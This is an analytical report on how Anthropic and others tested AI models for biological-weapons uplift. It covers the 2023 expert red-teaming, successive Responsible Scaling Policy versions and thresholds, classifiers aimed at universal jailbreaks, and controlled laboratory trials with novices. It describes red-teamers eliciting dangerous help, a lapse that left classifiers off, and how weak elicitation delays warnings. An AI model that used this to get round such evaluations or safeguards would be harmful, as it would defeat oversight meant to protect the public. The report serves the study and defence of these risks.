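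Private briefings only partly make up for this. Officials who are alarmed by a briefing have not verified its claims, because they see the examples the company selects and usually can't rerun the test. An independent body with security clearance could provide a stronger check by repeating the work and publishing its conclusion. Anthropic called for impartial third parties that could handle sensitive information and carry out national security evaluations.

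The dispute had consequences because policymakers were listening. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes Casagrande briefing White House officials on how chatbots could help people make dangerous viruses. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in the autumn of 2023, made biological threats a focus of model testing. It is impossible to say how much Anthropic's findings contributed, since others were raising the same concern. Jason Matheny, who ran the research institute RAND, had mentioned a similar concern to the Senate in March.

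### The White House commitments and government testing

Four days before the hearing, Anthropic and six other companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had agreed to voluntary commitments, published in full in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to red-team their models internally and externally, drawing on independent experts, and to give significant attention to whether a model lowers the barriers to developing biological, chemical or radiological weapons. Anthropic says it had also argued for these commitments, and its biology project was an early example of the kind of testing the companies promised.

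The commitments wouldn't have forced Anthropic to publish more. Where they mention particular models, they cover only those more powerful overall than any then available, and they list Claude 2 among the models a new one would have to surpass. They also require companies to report tests for dangerous capabilities only as far as it is "responsible to publicly disclose" them, which in practice each company could judge for itself. In the opening summary, companies promise to make the results of risk assessments public, without that exception.

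The agreement also had no means of enforcement. Fortune (2023) noted that it didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Blumenthal called the commitments "unspecific and unenforceable". In the Center for a New American Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the think tank's Paul Scharre welcomed the commitments as a first step but said they had to lead to binding regulation.

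The government's national security agencies already employed people who understood biological weapons and could have helped run such tests, but the government had no legal right to examine a company's model before release. Blumenthal pointed out that the law also set no standard for the testers. He had heard that another company used graduate students for work that Anthropic gave to leading specialists. Amodei agreed that testers needed a very high level of expertise, but he preferred a process that could change as people learned which tests worked, because a test that seems reliable may later prove not to be.

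Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that no government agency could match the resources going into these systems. He had seen estimates of roughly $10 billion a month for companies trying to build human-level AI, about ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American basic research. A government wouldn't have to match that spending to test models, because testing a model costs far less than building one, but it would still have to compete with the same companies for people who know how to get the most out of a model. ARC Evals' experience with Claude had shown how much technical help an outside team could need.

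Amodei wanted Congress to require safety tests before AI models are released, with government security experts running some of them. He also wanted it to fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, to develop the testing methods. He warned that regulation would be "a rubber stamp" without a way to measure the risk.

Peppin and colleagues record that by late 2024, government AI safety institutes in the United States and Britain were developing and running their own biological tests. But most of the evidence remained with the companies. According to *BioTIER*, most leading developers were running biosecurity evaluations by 2026 and kept them proprietary, although European Union AI Act obligations in force since August 2025 were pushing them to standardise how they analyse such risks.

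## How the findings entered the Responsible Scaling Policy

The biology project shaped company policy within two months. On 19 September 2023 Anthropic published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which included an assessment of how dangerous Claude 2 was. Anthropic wrote that this assessment was "informed by our work on frontier red teaming" and linked to the July post. It believed Claude 2 could give information relevant to a catastrophic attack, and sometimes information that was hard to find any other way. But the model did not yet appear to pose a significant risk of catastrophe, so Anthropic classed it as AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2).

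### ASL-2 and ASL-3

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Each level matches a degree of danger with a set of safeguards. ASL-1 covers systems that obviously can't cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program or a language model from 2018.

An ASL-2 model shows early signs of the abilities needed to cause a catastrophe but isn't yet a real danger. Without safeguards, it might supply information about weapons that adds little to what a search engine provides, or it might supply information that is hard to find elsewhere, but too inconsistently to make harm much more likely.

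An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of a deliberate catastrophe by giving more people dangerous abilities, lowering the cost of an attack or making new kinds of attack possible. A model also reaches ASL-3 if it shows early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic expected that models would first raise the risk from non-state attackers, such as terrorists and hacker groups.

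For misuse, the baseline is what people could already do in 2023 with sources such as search engines and textbooks. Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from this baseline so that no developer could excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's. A model could drop from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if defences against biological attack improved or the dangerous information became widely available, but not because a competitor had released an equally dangerous model.

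The description of ASL-2 closely matches what the biology specialists had reported in July, which was that models could give expert-level answers but did so infrequently in most areas. The findings seem to have helped Anthropic define the level as well as classify Claude 2. The classification also changed little for the company. ASL-2 safeguards include model cards, a usage policy, training to refuse harmful requests and classifiers that look for misuse, and Anthropic was already doing most of this. In its announcement, Anthropic assured customers that the policy would not alter current uses of Claude.

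Anthropic made the comparison with search engines its baseline before anyone had measured it. In the same document, it said that it still had to clearly define the baseline and what would count as a significant increase over it. It also wrote that earlier biological tests on "a model similar to Claude 2" had put that model strictly below ASL-3, though this was an expert judgement about a threshold that the company had not fully defined.

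### The model and the product

Anthropic ignores safeguards when it decides whether a model has reached ASL-3, because the model could be stolen. It judges the model by the most that anyone could get out of it through further training, better prompts and added tools, for less than 1% of the cost of the original training. A model also counts as ASL-3 if it is dangerous at any stage of training, even if later harmlessness training makes it refuse.

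Testing the product is a separate step:

| | Underlying model | Safeguarded product |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Could it help cause a catastrophe if someone removed its safeguards? | Can skilled attackers get dangerous help from it with the safeguards on? |
| Timing in version 1.0 | During training, and every three months | Before releasing an ASL-3 model |
| Result of failing | Anthropic pauses training unless ASL-3 security is ready | Anthropic doesn't release the model |

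For the product test, Anthropic promised to have world-class specialists work with skilled prompt writers. The product would pass if they couldn't get information accurate and detailed enough, often enough, to significantly help someone cause a catastrophe. Anthropic stressed that this went beyond a promise to do red-teaming, because failing the test would block the release.

Anthropic expected the work to take "at least many dozens of hours" on each subject, by people who specialise in that threat rather than students or general experts. The biology project exceeded this, at more than 150 hours, although its testers used a version of the model without some of the public product's safeguards. The requirement was loose, because Anthropic wrote it as an expectation that it might refine. It never applied to Claude 2, an ASL-2 model. Hours are also a crude measure, because experts who are bad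 at questioning a language model will make it look safe however long they take. Anthropic suggested adding controlled experiments with people about as skilled as real attackers.

### Deciding what to test

Anthropic planned to develop its misuse tests in a fixed order, starting with biology:

1. **Threat models.** Specialists work out who might attempt what kind of attack, by what method, how likely it is and how much harm it would do. They then consider how much a language model changes this.
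2. **Capabilities.** They identify which abilities in a model would raise the risk of those attacks by an unacceptable amount.
3. **Evaluations.** They look for something measurable that indicates a model has such an ability, or will have it after more training.

The order matters because a test's value depends on the reasoning that connects it to an attack. Hard virology questions are fairly easy to write and mark, but a model could answer all of them and still be no use at the point where real attackers get stuck. The July project had also begun with threat models, and Anthropic described the new work as a more systematic version of it, with a written report and a series of workshops. Anthropic wasn't yet publishing the results, and it admitted that there were disagreements "about every layer", including which threat models were right and how much extra risk was meaningful.

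The policy's autonomy test is much more specific than its biology test, which has no pass mark. The autonomy test has five sample tasks, each of which should take a human expert two to eight hours, and a budget of roughly $1,000 for each of the model's attempts. A model passes a task if it succeeds once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks triggers the warning. Secrecy is a good reason to leave out the biology questions, but it doesn't explain why the policy sets no pass mark for them.

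The policy also treats unreliability as a reason to think a model is safe in biology, but not in autonomy. There, one success in ten counts as a pass, because Anthropic expected that developers could easily raise a 10% success rate much higher. Under the autonomy rule, it would be worrying that the models in Casagrande's tests answered almost every biological question correctly at least some of the time.

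The difference has some basis, because an evaluator can see whether a computing task worked, whereas a novice may not recognise a correct answer about biology. Answering questions also falls far short of completing an attack. But if a little training can make a model reliable at one kind of task, it may do the same for another, and the ASL-3 definition explicitly includes capabilities that a little training can bring out. Claude 2 probably belonged at ASL-2, given that Anthropic still placed a much stronger model there in early 2025, but its unreliability was a weaker argument for this than the policy suggests.

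### The safety buffer

Testing a large model takes time, and training may continue in the meantime, so Anthropic wanted its tests to give a warning well before a model became dangerous. It measured this margin in effective compute, roughly the computing power that training the model would have taken without any improvements in method. It would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and aimed to set the warning so that a model that triggered it would still need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous.

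Suppose that the warning should go off at 100 units of effective compute and that danger begins at 600. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model just before it reaches 100 units, and the model narrowly avoids setting off the warning. The next test comes at just under 400 units. The warning goes off this time, and the remaining margin is

margin = buffer / testing interval = 6 / 4 = 1.5

The model's effective compute can therefore grow by another 50%, from 400 to 600 units, before it reaches the dangerous level. If training proceeds at a steady rate, the testers have two thirds as long to finish as the model took to go from 100 to 400 units.

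This assumes that the warning goes off where it should. If the testers are poor at drawing out what the model can do, it will go off late:

| Effective compute at which the warning really goes off | Next test, in the worst case | Position relative to danger at 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 1.5× margin |
| 150 | 600 | No margin |
| 200 | 800 | 1.33× past it |

In the worst case, an error of 1.5 times uses up all the protection left in the sixfold buffer. Setting the buffer also requires predicting what a model will be able to do with six times the effective compute, the kind of forecast that Anthropic's 2022 paper on predictability had described as difficult.

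Better prompts and tools can make a model more dangerous without another large training run, so Anthropic also promised to test every three months. If a test gave a warning before the security required for the next level was ready, the company would pause training. If it found that a model had already passed the dangerous level, it would lock down access to the model's parameters and consider deleting them.

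### The shortfalls of October 2024

When Anthropic replaced the policy on 15 October 2024, it published a list of ways in which it had fallen short of the first version:

- It finished its most recent evaluations three days late.
- It replaced the sample autonomy tasks without amending the policy, although one reading of the policy required an amendment.
- Some of its evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as best-of-N, in which the model answers several times and testers keep the best answer, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which it reasons in writing before answering.
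- In one domain, it had not explicitly designed its evaluations to establish the sixfold buffer.

The three-day delay is trivial, and Anthropic used the time to improve elicitation. The last two items matter more because both affect whether the safety buffer is large enough. Weak elicitation delays the warning, and without a test designed around the buffer, nobody knows how late the warning can come before the buffer is used up.

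Anthropic judged that all four had posed minimal risk and that it was unlikely to have missed much through weak elicitation. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead of a measured buffer, and argued that abilities were improving smoothly enough for this to work. That was probably true of its 2024 models. But Anthropic didn't name the domain or estimate how much better the models would have done with the missing techniques, so outsiders had little to check.

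The company then removed the buffer because, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluation was not mature enough to support a precise figure. The 2024 version also extended the three-month interval to six months, because frequent deadlines had left teams less time for thorough tests. Anthropic replaced the fixed 1% allowance for elicitation with a general requirement to match the effort it would expect from a real attacker.

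These reasons are sensible, and a number that nobody can calculate gives false reassurance. Still, outsiders could more easily have held Anthropic to the old rules, because a missed three-month deadline is easy to see, while people can disagree about whether a company has tried as hard as an attacker would.

Another change in 2024 made the policy stricter. Anthropic now had to make the case that a model was far enough below each threshold, rather than wait for a predefined test to set off a warning. Unclear evidence was no longer enough to treat a model as below a threshold.

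### ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4

That rule became important in May 2025. By then, a model reached the threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical background, such as an undergraduate degree, to make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet under ASL-2 after finding it sufficiently far below this threshold, although the model had improved on some biological tests. The company then decided to put stronger protections on its next and most advanced model, whether or not it had established that they were necessary.

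Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains the decision. Claude Opus 4 clearly did better than its predecessor on some proxy tests for weapons work, and its behaviour in sessions with expert red-teamers was more concerning. Some outside testers reported that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not determined that the model reached the threshold, but could no longer rule it out.

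Anthropic called this a precaution and said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 didn't need them. But the accompanying announcement said the policy requires the higher standard whenever the company has not yet determined that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold, which would arguably make the protections compulsory.

The new safeguards target universal jailbreaks, which work reliably across many questions. Consultations with biosecurity experts had led Anthropic to believe that most of the danger comes from long projects in which someone uses the model repeatedly. The specialists had taken much the same view in 2023. Classifiers therefore read the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of harmful material, at first only about biological weapons. They aren't meant to stop someone from looking up a single, widely available fact. Anthropic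 also pays outsiders to report jailbreaks, and it introduced more than 100 security controls to prevent theft. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold a model's parameters, which are so large that copying them slowly gives staff time to notice.

Anthropic had narrowed the security standard earlier that month to exclude sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a jailbreak was more likely than theft to lead to such use. In 2023, theft had been its main reason for disregarding a model's refusals.

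The first policy had predicted that the ASL-3 requirements might start to matter within "the next year or two". It took 20 months.

### The 2026 rewrite

| Version | Date | Changes relevant to biological risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Defines ASL-2 and ASL-3 and sets the buffer |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Drops the buffer; requires a case that a model is far enough below each threshold |
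| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds a threshold for substantial help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Separates Anthropic's own plans from its advice to the industry |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Makes clear that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Allows the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside review of its risk reports |
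| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Requires Anthropic to disclose when it has redacted a public risk report |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) opens by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. The most controversial change to the policy came in 2026, when version 3.0 dropped this commitment. Anthropic now lists the protections it plans to provide regardless of what its competitors do, and separately recommends measures for the whole industry, without promising to follow all of them if other companies don't.

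Its main argument is that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research or influence policy. Anthropic added that governments had been slow to act and that the strongest security might be impossible for a company to achieve alone. The thresholds had also proved harder to apply than Anthropic expected. Biology was in a "zone of ambiguity" where the company could show neither that the risk was low nor that it was high.

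*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes another of the company's reasons. If a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would have had to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause, which gave it an incentive not to admit that the model had crossed it.

Williams and Freund were initially rather negative about the rewrite. They thought that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously, and they doubted that a report admitting to high risk would get the same reaction. They worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also argued that if Anthropic believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should be campaigning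 harder for regulation.

They became more positive after studying the details. They had never thought a pause very likely, and they preferred an honest statement of what Anthropic would do to a promise it would break under pressure. They pointed out that the company had kept all its existing safeguards, and that the old policy already let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones.

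That clause dates from the second version. In the first, Anthropic wrote, "We commit to pause training before a model's capability level outstrips the Containment Measures". The first version allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only after Anthropic had consulted governments. It also excluded rivals' models from the baseline. People who read the 2023 policy as a promise to stop were right, and their loss of trust is reasonable even if Anthropic's argument about competition is right.

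Anthropic replaced the old commitment with a promise to publish safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks. Williams and Freund welcomed this but observed that the company still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. A report from August 2026 supports both points. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic downgraded its own verdict from February and disclosed that its biological classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. The public learned of this serious lapse because Anthropic had committed to reporting on itself, but only long after the lapse began.

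### The thresholds in 2026

The July 2026 policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's shorthand for them is CB-1 and CB-2.

| | CB-1: known weapons | CB-2: novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Who the model would help | People with a basic technical background | A well-funded team that includes people with recent doctorates |
| What it would do | Significantly help them make or obtain and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | Replace scarce specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds, in developing a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19 |
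| What Anthropic plans to do | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Apply protections at least that strong to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to such threats |

For novel weapons, Anthropic compares the team with one that has access only to the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic once measured models of Claude 2's generation against search engines and textbooks, so models it used to test are now part of the baseline.

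The rewrite matters most for biology if a model reaches CB-2. Under version 2.1, a model that gave substantial help to state weapons programmes would have needed more than ASL-3 protection. Anthropic now recommends that developers of CB-2 models have security strong enough to resist theft by states, but doesn't promise to provide it alone. The policy retains promises about delaying a model when Anthropic has a clear lead or when its competitors have strong safeguards, but reaching CB-2 wouldn't trigger them. They apply only to "highly capable" models, which the company defines by their ability to automate AI research. Outside review is also compulsory only for those models, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review of any risk report.

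Anthropic has judged several recent models to be between the two thresholds. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, places the model above CB-1 and below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5. That model's *System Card* (2026) reports results only modestly different from those of Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, and these limited its ability to replace scarce experts.

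Claude Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biological safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical or cybersecurity work must apply for access to Mythos. Because both forms have the same knowledge, protection depends on the safeguards and the vetting of users.

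Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 did not reach CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the evidence from the model's system card. Participants used the model on demanding scientific scenarios, and 27 of 32 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

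The time savings are based on estimates of what people would have managed without the model, the same kind of estimate Anthropic relied on in July 2023. The feasibility scores are more relevant to CB-2, because a team that reaches an unworkable plan in two days instead of fifteen hasn't replaced a leading specialist. The scores support Anthropic's judgement fairly well.

Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews each new system card, agreed with the decision but not with how Anthropic makes such decisions. He argued that the company gathers a lot of data and then goes by "vibes". He wanted to know what result would have put the model over the threshold, and he doubted that this approach would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Anthropic had acknowledged part of this problem in July, when it wrote that it could not yet specify in much detail which evaluations would show that a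 model had crossed a threshold.

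## Controlled trials of whether models help novices

Anthropic's lower threshold for biological weapons depends on whether a model would significantly help someone with a basic technical background. In 2023, the specialists could only estimate this help because they had no comparison group. In a controlled trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, so the two groups should be about equally able. If the group with the model does better by more than chance would explain, the model is probably the reason.

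In the largest laboratory trial so far, 69% of the novices who had AI models succeeded at one of the tasks, compared with 55% of those who had only the internet. A specialist who had watched only the group with AI might have overestimated how much the models helped.

### Studies on paper

The early studies tested written answers and plans, which are cheaper and safer to study than laboratory work. *Can Large Language Models Democratize Access to Dual-Use Biotechnology?* (Soice et al., 2023) was one of the first. OpenAI reviewed the evidence in January 2024 and listed that paper among several showing that people could get models to share information about biological threats, but it knew of only one study that had compared a model with existing resources.

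That study came from RAND. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes how RAND recruited 15 teams of three people and had each plan an act of biological misuse from one of four scenarios. Every team could use the internet. In each scenario, one team also had a chatbot and another had a different one. RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change" the risk of an attack. Walsh quotes a stronger version of the conclusion, that language models do not increase the risk, but such a small study could hardly support it. Even if the teams with one of the chatbots had beaten an internet-only team in all four scenarios, luck would produce that result one time in 16.

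OpenAI's study had 100 participants, half biologists with doctorates and half students. OpenAI randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4, and specialists graded their written answers without knowing which group each came from. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 averaged 0.25 points higher than students without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. The larger difference among experts may not be due to their expertise, because OpenAI gave only the experts a research version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions.

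OpenAI also noticed that its participants had found sensitive information online more easily than it had expected. This is a reason to be cautious about the 2023 claim that models could provide information people couldn't find through a search engine.

By 2025 the gains on written tasks were much larger. Anthropic gave people up to two days to write a plan for a hypothetical attack. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Plans written with Claude 4 models had substantially fewer critical failures, and biodefence experts scored them much higher. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Those who could use several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

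An effect that large is unlikely to be due to chance, although the study had only 57 participants, and ten of them did all the written and multiple-choice work. Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four sets that allowed the comparison, but the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. More surprisingly, the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. Nearly 90% of participants said the models' safeguards caused them little difficulty.

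### The 2025 laboratory trial

None of these studies shows whether a person could do the laboratory work itself. Anthropic had tried to find out in 2024 with a pilot in which eight people did basic laboratory tasks. It saw no benefit from Claude, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports another pilot, which was also too small to give a statistically significant result.

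Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the first large trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Anthropic helped pay for the trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

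The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half were from biological fields, so they reasonably matched the people Anthropic's threshold describes. All received four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then assigned 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biological content.

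Participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks over 39 four-hour sessions, using low-risk materials. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no written instructions and nobody to ask. They could try each task as often as they liked. The researchers registered their plans in advance, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed all three tasks that Hong and colleagues called core. Four people with access to models did so (5.2% of that group), compared with five people without access (6.6%).

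| Laboratory task | Succeeded with models | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary task | 82% | 78% |
| First core task | 69% | 55% |
| Second core task | 16% | 18% |
| Third core task | 18% | 12% |
| Additional task | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The P value for the main comparison is 0.759. This means that if the models made no difference and nine people were going to finish anyway, random assignment would put at least four of them in the model group about 76% of the time.

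The best evidence of a benefit comes from the first core task, where people with models also finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions (80% with models, 63% without), but excluding people who dropped out can make the two groups less comparable. Hong and colleagues also tested four tasks separately without adjusting for multiple comparisons. If the models had no effect and the tests were independent, at least one of the four would still look significant about 19% of the time.

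### How much nine completions can show

Nine completions among 153 people are too few to measure anything but a very large effect. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that one or two lucky participants could change the result. If two more people with models had finished, the completion rates would have been 7.8% with models and 6.6% without, and the main result would have been that people with models did better.

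The researchers had planned for many more completions. They had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a gap that wide 90% of the time. They later calculated how well the trial could detect smaller effects, given how few people in the internet group finished. It had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. From a base of 6.6%, the sum is

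odds without models = 5 / 71 = 0.070

doubled odds = 0.141, or a success rate of 0.141 / 1.141 = 12.3%

The trial had only a little over a one in three chance of detecting an effect if the models had nearly doubled the share of novices who finished. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would mean a success rate of about 17%. The main result is therefore decent evidence against a huge effect but very weak evidence against a moderate one.

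Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks together, allowing for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. They estimated that AI models would raise the success rate on a typical task of this kind about 1.4-fold. If the statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability (the 95% credible interval) that the true value lies between 0.74, a reduction of about a quarter, and 2.62. They put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. The estimated gain for completing the three core tasks was slightly smaller, at 1.32-fold.

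This is the most informative number in the study, but the researchers chose the analysis after the trial had produced so few completions. It also depends on the assumption that results on one task are evidence about results on the others.

People with models also tended to get further before they stopped. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the model group had the higher completion rate at 21 of them. These steps are not separate tests, because anyone who reaches a late step must have passed the earlier ones. A group that starts well will therefore stay ahead for several steps even if the models give no further help. In a separate analysis of how far each person got, the estimated probability of a benefit was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The models probably helped people get started and make progress, which matters because someone with more than eight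 weeks might go on to finish.

### Why the models helped less than expected

The result surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people for forecasts before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. Virologists were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%.

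The virologists' two figures imply a gain of about 1.3-fold, very close to the trial's later estimate. They seem to have misjudged how hard the work is for a beginner more than how much the models help. The specialists' opinions that Anthropic relied on in 2023 depended on a similar guess about that difficulty.

Many participants may have used the models poorly. Two fifths of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph may be the easiest way to show a model what went wrong. But people who used the models more heavily did no better on the first core task, so practice alone may not have solved the problem. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

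Another explanation is that the work depends on tacit knowledge, but the trial's evidence for this is mixed. Hong and colleagues had expected the first core task to be hard because people traditionally learn such work from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, had already warned that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. But very few people in either group completed the other two core tasks.

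The models' own mistakes were part of the reason. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for the second core task, which included some decisions that people could make at a computer. The original analysis had suggested that 56 people in the model group made those decisions correctly and that most then failed at the manual work. The new analysis found that only 29 began their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded, so manual skill looks like a smaller barrier than it did in the original analysis.

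The 29 may have been more able than the rest, so 41% probably overestimates how well the whole group would have done with good advice. Bad advice also can't explain why the internet group did no better. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of these consequential mistakes and handled badly written questions better. They expect that a new trial could find a larger benefit.

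### Why a 2025 trial can't settle the question in 2026

According to METR (2026), a team of four spent more than a year preparing the trial, and the whole project cost $1.9 million. METR was formerly ARC Evals, and its researcher Luca Righetti was one of the trial's senior authors. AI companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four leading models came out while the trial was running. Participants got two new ones partway through, the second with only a few sessions left. When the results appeared in February 2026, the models available to the public were newer than most of those in the trial.

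METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, with several models at once, and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run before each release. This would work for a model that stays on its developer's servers, because the developer can strengthen the safeguards if a trial shows that the model helps novices, but not for a model whose parameters anyone can download, since nobody can recall them.

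The trial also left out much of what a real attacker would face. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately, so even the nine who finished did not show that they could carry out a whole project. But a determined attacker could spend far longer than 156 hours and might use the models more skilfully. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

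A trial of novices also does not show how much a model helps people who are already skilled. Most of the biosecurity experts interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* were more worried about sophisticated attackers than about beginners. METR thinks trials with teams of experts are feasible but considerably harder to run, partly because success is difficult to define when the research is new.

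### The "zone of ambiguity"

Six days after the date on the trial paper, Anthropic said that its models now passed most of the biological tests it could run quickly. It could therefore no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, though passing the tests was not a strong argument that the risk was high. Anthropic gave this "zone of ambiguity" as one reason for rewriting its policy. It had supported the laboratory trial in the hope of clearer evidence, but found those results ambiguous too.

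The reason is that a quick test of knowledge is much more useful when a model fails it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model able to give a novice dangerous help would pass the test 99% of the time, and that a model unable to do so would pass 95% of the time because it also knows a lot of biology:

effect of a pass on the odds that the model is dangerous = 0.99 / 0.95 = 1.04

effect of a failure = 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2

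If a model fails such a test, the odds that it helps novices fall to a fifth of what they were, while a pass raises them by only 4%. Early models failed these tests, which was reassuring. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outscoring 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Another such test adds very little evidence if a model is almost certain to pass it.

Anthropic's description fits the published evidence. Zhang and colleagues found a fourfold gain on tasks done at a computer, while Hong and colleagues found a gain in the laboratory that might be zero or more than double. Anthropic admits that its uncertainty made its case weak when it tried to persuade other companies and governments to act. This was a setback, because the company had hoped that reaching a danger threshold would produce evidence that would convince others.

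Other developers' statements also became less confident. According to Transformer, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 in December 2025 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. Around the time the trial results came out, Anthropic wrote that it was unsure how far the help it measured in tests would carry over to the real world.

### The 2023 forecast against later evidence

Amodei had warned the Senate of a substantial risk that, within two to three years, models without safeguards would fill in all the missing steps towards a biological weapon. The two-year mark fell on 25 July 2025, during the laboratory trial, so the trial was a well-timed test of his forecast. The models had no biological classifiers, as in his forecast, and the participants were the kind of people he expected to gain new abilities from AI.

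Two years after the forecast, it had not come true for novices. Models did not measurably increase the number who completed the core tasks, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models were still getting important steps wrong. The trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate, so it can't show that models made no difference. But if models had been reliably supplying "all the missing steps", the share of novices who finished should have been well above 5%.

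The three-year mark was in July 2026, and the evidence for that date is of a different kind, Anthropic's own assessment. On 1 September, the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon". That is much closer to what Amodei described, though it still falls short of supplying every step. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described laboratory trials with more advanced models as future work.

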